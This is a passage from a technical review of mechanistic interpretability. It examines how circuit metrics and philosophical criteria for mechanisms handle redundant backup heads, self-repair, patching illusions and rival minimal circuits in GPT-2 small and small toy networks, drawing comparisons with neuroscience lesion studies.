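The sum has seven terms when S contains three name movers: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Now suppose that three components are each sufficient for a behaviour. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three destroys the behaviour, so the triple interaction is 1. If two of them form the primary set, the sum for the third is 1, even though no test of pairs would detect it.

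The method needs little computation because it never calculates the seven terms separately. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact. Calculating only the pairwise interactions would take 567. With 48 prompts on one graphics processor, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

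Adding all the interactions together also loses information, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The score compares only the sizes of the two effects, so a head that switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it would score zero if the size of its effect stayed the same.

### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight backup name movers on Wang and colleagues' list above the other 133 candidates. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup (0.5 is chance). CoAx scored 0.941. Among the standard methods that use only the intact model, the gradient-based AtP\* did best, with 0.665. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603.

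Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model's damaged and intact states. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone, which the researchers call conditional energy, gives 0.758 because it also picks out heads that were already important before the damage. Using the difference in AtP\* between the two states gives 0.938.

Because only eight of the 141 candidates are listed backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still put many other heads near the top. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking include only four of the listed backups, and the top 20 include six. AtP\* has none in its top eight.

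The contrast with intact-state methods is also weaker than the scores of 0.941 and 0.665 suggest. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by "co-activation", which measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking requires no ablation and scored 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96. Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfect backup can look the same as an irrelevant part applies only to measurements of one component at a time, whereas co-activation compares components with one another. The attention ranking relies on knowing what name movers do.

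The team also tested whether removing *any* three heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the model's output. With these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Small mistakes in the primary set matter less. A primary set of one name mover gave 0.94, and adding one wrong head to the correct trio gave 0.92, although adding four wrong heads gave 0.74.

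#### Freezing the recovered heads

A high ranking doesn't show that a head performs the repair, so Gong and colleagues repeated their freezing experiment, holding CoAx's top eight heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers. Freezing these heads reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the listed backups and 0.27 for freezing eight random heads.

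But a large loss from freezing doesn't prove that the heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP\* lowered the lead by 1.36, although none of them is on the list. Copy suppression may explain this. Freezing negative name mover 10.7 at its normal output stops it from easing its suppression of the right name, which lowers the lead even though 10.7 never took over another head's job. The team also tried ranking heads by their direct effect on the lead. This ranking repeatedly selected 10.7, and freezing its top eight heads lowered the lead by 1.62.

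### When a better completeness score picks worse heads

Gong and colleagues next added each method's top eight heads to a circuit that had the name movers but no backups. If F is the average lead of the right name, a circuit's response to losing the name movers is

$$r(C) = F(C) - F(C \setminus S),$$

and its incompleteness is the gap between this response and the full model's, $|r(M) - r(C)|$. Before they added any heads, the gap was 0.47.

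They also ran a "knockout" test, removing the name movers and the eight selected heads together from the full model. They compared the resulting lead with the lead after removing the name movers and the eight *listed* backups. A distance of zero would mean that the two removals had the same effect on every prompt.

| Heads added | Listed backups among them | Incompleteness | Lead lost when frozen | Distance from the listed knockout |
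|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed backups | 8 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Conditional energy | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| AtP\* | 0 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 2.70 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.40 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| Random | 0.25 on average | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.24 |

CoAx lowers incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, and conditional energy lowers it further, to 0.18. But the heads selected by conditional energy include only one listed backup, and removing these heads matches the effect of knocking out the listed heads less closely than removing random heads does. Choosing members by lowest incompleteness would mean replacing the listed backups with the conditional energy selection.

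The list could be wrong rather than the score. The knockout test can't rule this out because it uses the list as its standard. The freezing test doesn't use the list, and its result is also evidence against the conditional energy heads. Stopping them from responding causes a loss of only 0.03, which is within the variation between sets of prompts. Their combined responses contribute almost nothing to the repair, although individual responses may cancel each other out.

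These heads can still produce a good score because incompleteness reduces each circuit to one number. Suppose removing the name movers lowers the full model's lead from 2.6 to 2.3. A circuit whose lead falls from 1.0 to 0.7 has an incompleteness of zero because both leads fall by 0.3, even though the circuit does the task much worse and may do it by different means. Any heads with large effects in the damaged circuit can shift that number, whether or not they sustain the behaviour in the full model.

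Wang and colleagues' original definition is more demanding because it requires the circuit and model to match whichever of the circuit's components a researcher removes. Gong and colleagues removed only the name movers. If they also removed the eight added heads from both the circuit and the model, a circuit with the wrong heads would have no backups left, while the full model would still have its real ones. Researchers should be able to detect the mistake from the resulting gap. A low score on one removal is therefore weak evidence that the added heads belong, although a high score shows that the circuit responds differently from the model.

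Measuring damage doesn't solve the problem either. When the team removed the name movers and the listed backups, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts. When they removed the AtP\* heads instead, it did so on only 18%. A measure that gives higher scores for more damage, such as the one Chen and colleagues use, would therefore rank the AtP\* heads higher, even though they include none of the listed backups.

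### What the analyst has to know already

CoAx searches for components that back up a given set of heads, so the analyst has to choose those heads first. Gong and colleagues describe finding this primary set as a separate problem. It is a serious one, because single ablations can miss both of two redundant components, as in Model 1, and an analyst who relied on them would have no primary set to start from. For IOI, years of work on GPT-2 small had already identified the name movers.

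The list of correct answers is also not independent of CoAx, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups in a similar way, by measuring heads' effects after ablating the name movers. Ranking heads by how much their direct effects change imitates that procedure more closely and matches the list even better, at 0.971.

Gong and colleagues responded by drawing up a second list without removing any components. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the answer in the intact model, and found five, three of which are on the original list. CoAx scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. One of the two new heads, 11.6, is also classed as a backup name mover by Ahmad and colleagues. These results are some evidence that CoAx doesn't merely reproduce the original selection, but they cover only five heads in one small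 model.

#### Weaker evidence beyond IOI

No comparable list exists for other behaviours, so the team froze heads one at a time after removing a primary set and used the resulting loss to measure how much each head contributed to the repair. They did this for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), with three prompt formats each. The correlation between a head's CoAx score and its contribution was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). The relationship is probably real, but it is too weak for an auditor to use it to predict which heads will compensate.

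They also tried CoAx on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, which had to predict the second half of a repeated random sequence. They removed four induction heads and then ten more that each method selected. Removing the heads CoAx selected did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but in three of them, removing the next-strongest induction heads did even more. Averaged across model families, the damage was 6.70 times that from random heads for CoAx and 6.86 times for AtP\*, which uses no information from the damaged model. Damage also does not prove that the right heads were removed, as the IOI results show.

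### Joint silencing in animals

Neuroscientists also have to choose which parts to disable and whether to disable them together. In monkeys and other primates, for example, two brain structures, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one disrupts these movements only briefly, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit, according to *Methods matter*, a review of techniques for disabling parts of the brain.

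Li and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced premotor cortex in mice to study how the animals plan a movement. The mice had to remember briefly which way to lick, and neurons in both hemispheres encoded the plan. When the researchers silenced one hemisphere, its activity returned to the normal pattern soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the hemispheres are partly redundant and that each can restore the other's activity.

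Silencing both sides doesn't by itself show that one side restores the other. According to the Janelia research institute's account of the work, *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions*, the team also disconnected the hemispheres and silenced one, which then failed to recover even though the other was undisturbed. Blocking a connection separates two explanations that joint removal leaves open, as freezing does in a network. But restoration in a transformer can't be mutual, because later heads can respond to the loss of earlier ones but not the reverse.

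Redundancy also differed between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, found that both hemispheres normally carried the same information about the planned movement. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere erased the plan from the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. Moving the touch that guided the task from the right whiskers to the left reversed this asymmetry. Two parts can therefore carry the same information even if they cannot replace each other, which is a reason to be cautious about identifying backups by co-activation.

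#### Temporary and permanent removal

Silencing a part can also make it look necessary when it isn't. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats whose motor cortex was permanently destroyed performed it normally 5 to 10 days later, without practising in between.

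In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song. Silencing Nif with a drug reduced an adult's song to something like a young bird's babbling. But after permanent damage to Nif on both sides, the birds sang almost normally when they started again two days later. Otchy and colleagues then damaged Nif on one side while recording from HVC. HVC's activity was abnormal at first and some songs were badly degraded, but both recovered over the next few days. Suddenly silencing Nif had disturbed HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted.

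Hu and colleagues compare this with self-repair, since in both cases the result of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds. But self-repair hides the contribution of a component that matters, while the disturbance of HVC made Nif wrongly appear necessary for the song. Removing several components at once reduces the error from self-repair but can make the other error worse, because the remaining components receive even more unusual input. Conditional energy may be prone to this second error, since it selects components that have a large effect in the damaged model.

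A network with fixed weights cannot recover over two days as the finch did. Self-repair happens within a single run, and later components never adjust to the missing input. A researcher could retrain the network briefly after an ablation and see whether the behaviour returns, but the result would be ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out the same ambiguity in animals, where recovery from a lesion can mean either that the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area has compensated for its loss.

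## Where do the philosophical criteria and the circuit metrics disagree?

Two researchers could run the same ablations on GPT-2 small and disagree about whether a head belongs to the circuit, because they apply different standards. Matched interlevel experiments (MIE) test one component at a time. The experimenter has to specify what the component does, observe it doing this while the model performs the task, and test it with activity of the same kind. Faithfulness and completeness are measured for a whole set of components and depend only on the model's output. Two circuits that produce the same logits under the same ablations therefore get the same scores, even if their heads do different things.

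Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can show that the answer depends on a head, but the result usually fits several accounts of what the head does. They recommend stating the supposed operation first, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the name movers, but separately from their three metrics, so the result does not affect the circuit's faithfulness score. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. This was true in over 95% of samples for the name movers and under 20% for an average head.

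Testing components as a set can also give a different answer from testing them one at a time. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.02 to the logit difference, whatever else is present. A circuit without them falls short by 2.00, more than half of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56, so it is badly unfaithful. But each head falls below the 1% threshold (about 0.036) that Wang and colleagues used for minimality, so no circuit could pass both tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note more generally that a circuit can't always satisfy faithfulness, completeness and minimality together. MIE sets no minimum effect, so all 100 heads could qualify under it.

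### Minimality and the path test

Minimality is the only one of the three metrics that assesses components individually, and it resembles Woodward's test for contributing causes (the path test). A cause passes Woodward's test if changing it changes the effect under at least one setting of the other paths. A component passes minimality if removing it changes the circuit's score enough after at least one set K of other components has been removed. Both tests can therefore admit redundant parts. For example, Wang and colleagues justified including induction head 5.9 by first removing both negative name movers, then showing that removing 5.9 as well lowered the circuit's score from 4.07 to 3.33.

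In the path test the researcher changes the input and lets the component respond, while in the minimality test the researcher changes the component directly. A component that ignores the input always fails the path test, but it can pass the minimality test if zero ablation disrupts something later in the model. Mean ablation brings the two tests closer together, because removing a head then has an effect only if its output on the sentence differs from its average on the reference sentences.

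Minimality also depends on the rest of the proposed circuit, because the researchers have already ablated everything outside it. Suppose two heads form an AND gate and the circuit includes only one of them. The gate is already off because the other head is ablated, so removing the included head changes nothing, and that head fails the minimality test for every K. Both heads pass the path test, which covers the whole network.

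Averaging can also hide a component. If a head raises the correct name's lead by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half, removing it leaves the average unchanged. The path test would find the head if researchers applied it to each sentence separately.

### Name movers and their backups

Head 9.9 belongs to the circuit by either standard. It satisfies MIE if any change in the output counts, and removing it from the circuit lowers the logit difference by an amount equal to 10% of the model's logit difference.

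The backup name movers are less uniform. In the intact model, head 10.10 already attends to names and copies them, much like a name mover. Noising and denoising both show that it helps the model produce the right answer, so it satisfies MIE in the same way as head 9.9.

Wang and colleagues observed that head 11.2 instead attends more to the repeated name and mainly promotes that name, which is the wrong answer. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that 11.2 helps only after the name movers are removed. If the activity is promoting the name that occurs once, 11.2 fails the observation condition and MIE can't establish that it belongs. Yet 11.2 scores higher on minimality than the other two heads. With the name movers and several other backups already removed, removing 11.2 reduces the model's logit difference by 12%, compared with 6% for 10.10. The minimality score measures how much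 11.2 can contribute, but it doesn't show that the head was doing something else before the other heads were removed.

### Heads that lower the score

Negative name movers attend to the right name and reduce its logit, so a circuit can appear to do the task better without them. In Wang and colleagues' minimality experiments, removing both negative heads raised the circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07, 14% higher than the full model's 3.56.

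The metrics treat this omission differently:

- **Task performance.** Any measure that simply rewards a larger logit difference, such as the benchmark score CPR, favours leaving the negative heads out.
- **Faithfulness.** The gap between circuit and model should penalise overshooting, but here it shrinks from 0.94 to 0.51, because the intact circuit fell short by more than the reduced one overshoots. If we instead use the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues report for the intact circuit, the omission makes the gap only slightly worse. CMD, which also measures distance from the model, has the same weakness at any one circuit size.
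- **Completeness.** This metric should detect the omission. When researchers remove the name movers from the full model, the negative heads suppress the right name less, which reduces the damage. A circuit without negative heads lacks this protection, so its score should fall further than the model's.
- **Minimality.** It justifies keeping the negative heads in a circuit that has them, but it can't detect that they are missing.

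Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If a circuit omits one head that adds 1 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1, its faithfulness gap is zero. This may be why the naive IOI circuit, which has neither the backup nor the negative heads, has a smaller gap than the full circuit.

Whether the negative heads satisfy MIE depends on how we define the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", stimulating head 10.7 should weaken that preference, so the stimulation test fails. If the phenomenon is the *size* of the preference, both inhibiting and stimulating 10.7 change it, so both tests succeed. The observation test also succeeds, because 10.7 reliably attends to names and lowers their logits.

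### Components that never change

Craver and colleagues use a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle joining the two pedal cranks, as an example of a component that MIE can't detect. Removing the bracket stops the bicycle from moving, so inhibition succeeds. But altering it can't drive the bicycle forward, so stimulation fails. The bracket also stays the same whether or not anyone pedals, so there is no response to observe. They still count it as a component because it is part of an event that happens between the pedalling and the movement. They think every mechanism relies on stable structures like this.

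Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket is between the pedalling and the movement only in space and time. Pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so no causal path runs through it. They compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there. If such standing conditions counted as components, gravity and moderate temperatures would belong to almost every mechanism. Craver's 2007 account could exclude these by admitting only parts of the bicycle, but the 2021 account no longer requires components to be parts of a larger object. Under No De-Coupling, the bracket is not a constituent, because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

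Circuit researchers can easily restrict membership to parts of the network, but that still leaves every head whose average output later components rely on. Whether such a head counts then depends on the ablation. Suppose component c writes 2 on every sentence, and a name signal s is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component computes

$$y = \max(0,\; s + c - 2),$$

which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Mean ablation replaces c's output of 2 with its average, also 2, so nothing changes and c appears irrelevant. Zero ablation makes y equal max(0, 1 + 0 − 2) = 0 on the clean prompt, so c appears essential. Optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage, always leaves such a component out, because its own output is one of the constants available.

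Whether a component's output counts as constant depends on the reference sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a head that signalled only that *some* name had occurred twice would write the same thing on all of them. Averaging over IOI sentences would preserve that signal and leave the head out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the signal. The head is like the bracket relative to IOI sentences but a working part relative to the sentences with unrelated names.

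The dispute is therefore easier to settle for a circuit than for a bicycle. A researcher who wants to know why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" can leave out components whose output is the same for both names, but an engineer who plans to delete everything outside the circuit has to keep them, because the other components need that constant input.

### The cases compared

Even an unrelated head, which should be the easiest case, rarely has an effect of exactly zero. If a head responds slightly to the names and shifts the logit difference by 0.01, a literal reading of MIE could count it as part of the mechanism, while a 1% threshold would exclude it unless its effect were larger for some K.

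| Component | MIE | Minimality with mean ablation | Does leaving it out worsen faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary name mover (9.9) | Established, if small effects count | In | Yes |
| Backup that already copies names (10.10) | Established, if small effects count | In | Not reliably |
| Backup that normally favours the wrong name (11.2) | Not established | In | Not reliably |
| Negative name mover (10.7) | Established only if the phenomenon is the size of the preference | In | Not reliably |
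| Always needed, with constant output | Not established | Out (in with zero ablation) | No (yes with zero ablation) |
| Unrelated head | Not established | Out, if no K reveals an effect | No |

### Patching a normally inactive pathway

The Matching condition of MIE limits experiments to a component's normal kind and range of activity, and none of the circuit metrics has an equivalent. A dispute about patching parts of an MLP layer shows why the condition matters and how hard it is to apply.

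Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers, which use that signal. The signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream. They patched one *direction* in the MLP, a weighted combination of its 3,072 neurons, rather than the whole layer. They found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses optimisation to look for the direction whose patching best changes the answer.

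Patching this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order removed 46.7% of the right name's lead, but patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%. The layer's output is a linear function of its neurons' activations, so the rest of the layer must have cancelled the effect of that one direction.

#### A three-unit example

Makelov and colleagues explain the result with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units and an output y, where

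$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit h<sub>1</sub> is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h<sub>2</sub> is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h<sub>3</sub> appears to carry the signal.

Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the sum h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> from a run on x = 5.

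1. The patch sets the sum to 5 and leaves the difference h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> at 1.
2. The hidden units therefore become 3, 2 and 1.
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The patch works by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to locate the signal somewhere the network doesn't normally use.

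Whether Matching excludes this patch depends on whether we apply it to the sum, the complete hidden state, or each unit. The sum is 5 on any ordinary run with x = 5, so its patched value is within the normal range. The complete hidden state (3, 2, 1) never occurs on an ordinary run, but a strict rule against new combinations would also exclude patching h<sub>3</sub>, which gives (1, 0, 5). Matching excludes this patch and allows the h<sub>3</sub> patch only if we apply it to each unit separately, because h<sub>2</sub> is never 2 on an ordinary run.

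That solution assumes the three units are the right parts. We can rewrite the output as

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3,$$

which is x − x + x on ordinary inputs. On this description, the sum does carry the input, and the difference cancels it. The path test would then admit the sum, since changing x changes y through it when the other two quantities stay fixed. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their example, but they argue that it isn't in GPT-2 small, where attention heads and MLPs do visibly different kinds of work.

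#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the phenomenon will be common but deny that it is an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks represent information. A layer's activations naturally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation may lie partly in those directions.

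They aim this point at a test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions. The test deletes the part of the patched direction that can't affect the layer's output, and then repeats the patch. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 did much better on a similar test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (An effect above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

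Wu and colleagues apply the same test to h<sub>3</sub> in the three-unit network. With the ignored part deleted, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that both teams regard as genuine fails the test. But this calculation uses a shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector gives hidden values of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The sum of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> also gives 5 after rescaling. Both directions fail the test with shortened vectors and pass it with rescaled ones, so the test can't separate them in this network.

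GPT-2 small provides better evidence, because there we can apply Matching to what the MLP passes to later layers. Makelov and colleagues measured the layer's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Normally, this output differs only weakly between the two orders of the names. After the patch, it differed strongly and in the opposite direction, and fell outside its usual range. The patch therefore fails Matching at the layer's output, even though the patched value came from a real IOI sentence.

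This doesn't prove that the layer is uninvolved. It might contain two signals that normally cancel, as the name movers and negative name movers partly do. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. Their argument also implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these layers were involved. Head 10.7 is different because it opposes the name movers on ordinary runs, and a researcher can ablate it separately.

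Matching also excludes dormant backups. But a backup becomes active when the main part fails, whereas removing other units would never move h<sub>2</sub> away from 0. Researchers could therefore relax Matching to allow any state that the network itself produces after an ablation. This would admit the backup and still exclude the patch through h<sub>2</sub>.

### Thresholds and joint tests

The two teams also disagree about whether the MLP result is large enough to matter. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a drop in the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three effects of this size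 would reliably change the answer. On a typical IOI sentence, where the odds favour the right name by about 33 to 1, losing 46.7% of the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1.

A metric can set a minimum effect size, which MIE does not, but a threshold for changed answers would exclude too much if researchers applied it to single components. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head of layer 8 separately for the name-position signal, and patching the best direction in any one head changed 0% of answers. Those heads include 8.6 and 8.10, two of the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these two together changed under 20% of answers, while patching the layer's combined attention output changed about 48%. The heads carry the signal jointly, so researchers need to test them as a set. MIE doesn't include such a test or a way to tell when the list of components is complete.

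Conversely, observation could reveal mistakes that output scores don't. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the heads that most improved the completeness score hardly contributed to self-repair. Researchers could check such heads by removing the name movers and recording whether the remaining heads start attending to the right name and promoting it.

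## If several circuits pass the tests, is there a fact about which is the mechanism?

More than one circuit may pass every test. In Model 1, a and b each copy the input, and either is enough to turn y on. A circuit containing only a therefore reproduces the behaviour exactly, and so does one containing only b. Statisticians call it non-identifiability when several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well.

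### How many circuits fit?

Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in networks small enough to test every possibility. They listed all the subnetworks, kept those that reproduced the network's outputs without error, and listed every way of reading the neurons in each as logic gates. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 error-free circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

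XOR has only four possible inputs, so it doesn't constrain an explanation much. A language task has far more inputs, but a language model also has far more subnetworks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations in the small networks grew dramatically with network size.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival IOI circuits in GPT-2. After their optimiser found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the sentences. As they collected 20 such circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a good circuit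 with just three edges, and for each of those edges they found another good circuit without it, so no edge belongs to every good circuit.

The researchers conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, so backup heads, which respond to damage, can't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show two circuits working side by side as a and b do in Model 1. When the researchers deleted the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Their optimiser rewards circuits whose removal has this effect. Either the second circuit needs the edges it shares with the first, or edges outside both circuits interfere with it. Setting 96% of the model's edges to zero also puts the rest in a state that the model never enters by itself, so the optimiser may have found edges that *can*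 do the task in that state rather than edges that normally do it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a smaller-scale test on language models from three families. The researchers took groups of neurons and tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative sufficient subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The results also depended heavily on the ablation method, since zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

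Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found distinct circuits that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the analyst's choices instead and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The results don't necessarily conflict, because changing the method of analysis can pick out a different function, while changing the input sentences may only find another version of the same one.

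### Four kinds of minimality

Choosing the smallest circuit seems an obvious way to eliminate rivals, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a network that combines six parts by XOR. Its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its parts are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

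where ⊕ means XOR. Any value XORed with itself is 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs $x_2$ on every input.

| Notion | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part makes it unfaithful | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it unfaithful | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
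| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts makes it unfaithful | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts | $\{v_1\}$ |

The examples are theirs except for the first. They use the first five parts there, but that circuit is also locally minimal.

The three-part circuit shows how removing one part at a time can mislead. Without $v_1$, the circuit outputs $x_1 \oplus x_1$, which is always 0. Without just $v_2$ or just $v_3$, it outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$. All three parts therefore look indispensable, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together because $v_1$ is faithful by itself.

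We could call $v_1$ the mechanism and say that the other parts cancel out, or we could equally say that $v_2$ and $v_4$ compute $x_2$ while $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$ cancel. In the intact network, flipping any one of the first five parts flips the output, so single interventions don't favour either description.

A search that starts from the whole network and deletes parts one at a time doesn't reach even a subset-minimal circuit here. It can delete only $v_6$, because deleting any other part changes the output, so it stops with five parts. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. XOR violates this condition, because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. Language models can violate it too, for example when adding a negative name mover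 takes a circuit's score outside the accepted range.

Researchers can guarantee monotonicity by proving that a circuit stays faithful over suitable continuous ranges of inputs and replacement activations. These proofs are slow. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, finding a circuit guaranteed to be faithful over a range of inputs took about 10 minutes, while a search that only tested samples took 0.3 seconds. But only 19% of the circuits from the faster search were faithful throughout the range.

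None of the four notions can choose between {a} and {b} in Model 1, because both circuits satisfy all of them.

### The cost of finding minimal circuits

Even where a smallest circuit exists, it may be impractical to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. Finding a circuit below a given size that gives the model's output on just one input is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists think none exists. If the circuit must match the model on all inputs, the problem falls in a class believed to be even harder. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and neither do the five kinds of approximation they considered. Counting the minimal circuits to learn how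 many rivals there are is also intractable.

A quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one part it fails without, takes far fewer tests to find than a locally minimal one, from which no single part can be removed. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, the researcher puts the parts in order and repeatedly halves the range to find a point where removing one more part from one end makes the circuit fail. This takes about 15 tests for a model with 32,491 edges, like GPT-2 small. Trying to delete each edge once takes 32,491 tests, and repeating that pass until the circuit is locally minimal could take about a billion.

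Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why ACDC, which deletes one connection at a time, gives useful but uneven results. ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many superfluous parts. Their hardness results describe the worst case, and the structure of trained networks could make the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

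### Which parts belong when minimal circuits differ?

Suppose a researcher has nevertheless found every subset-minimal circuit. Model 1 has two, {a} and {b}. The XOR network has five: $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The researcher could count a component as part of the mechanism if it belongs to all the minimal circuits, to at least one, or to the smallest.

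| A part belongs if it is in | Model 1 | XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Every minimal circuit | Neither a nor b | No part |
| At least one minimal circuit | Both a and b | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| The smallest minimal circuit | a or b, with no way to choose | $v_1$ |

Requiring a part to be in every minimal circuit identifies bottlenecks, but if there is a complete alternative route, no part qualifies. The three-edge result suggests that this would happen for IOI. Adolfi and colleagues describe a related idea, the "necessary circuit", in two ways that give different answers in Model 1. Informally, it is the neurons that all minimal circuits share, and Model 1 has none. Their formal definition requires a set that contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit. In Model 1 that set is {a, b}, and removing it is guaranteed to stop the behaviour. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour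 needs a set of the second kind, though finding a small one is also NP-hard.

Counting anything that appears in at least one minimal circuit as part of the mechanism handles redundancy better, and No De-Coupling treats its minimal sets in the same way. But it is hard to know how much this rule would include. The combined set of edges in Chen, Jin and colleagues' IOI circuits kept growing as they found more circuits, so the rule might eventually include much of the model.

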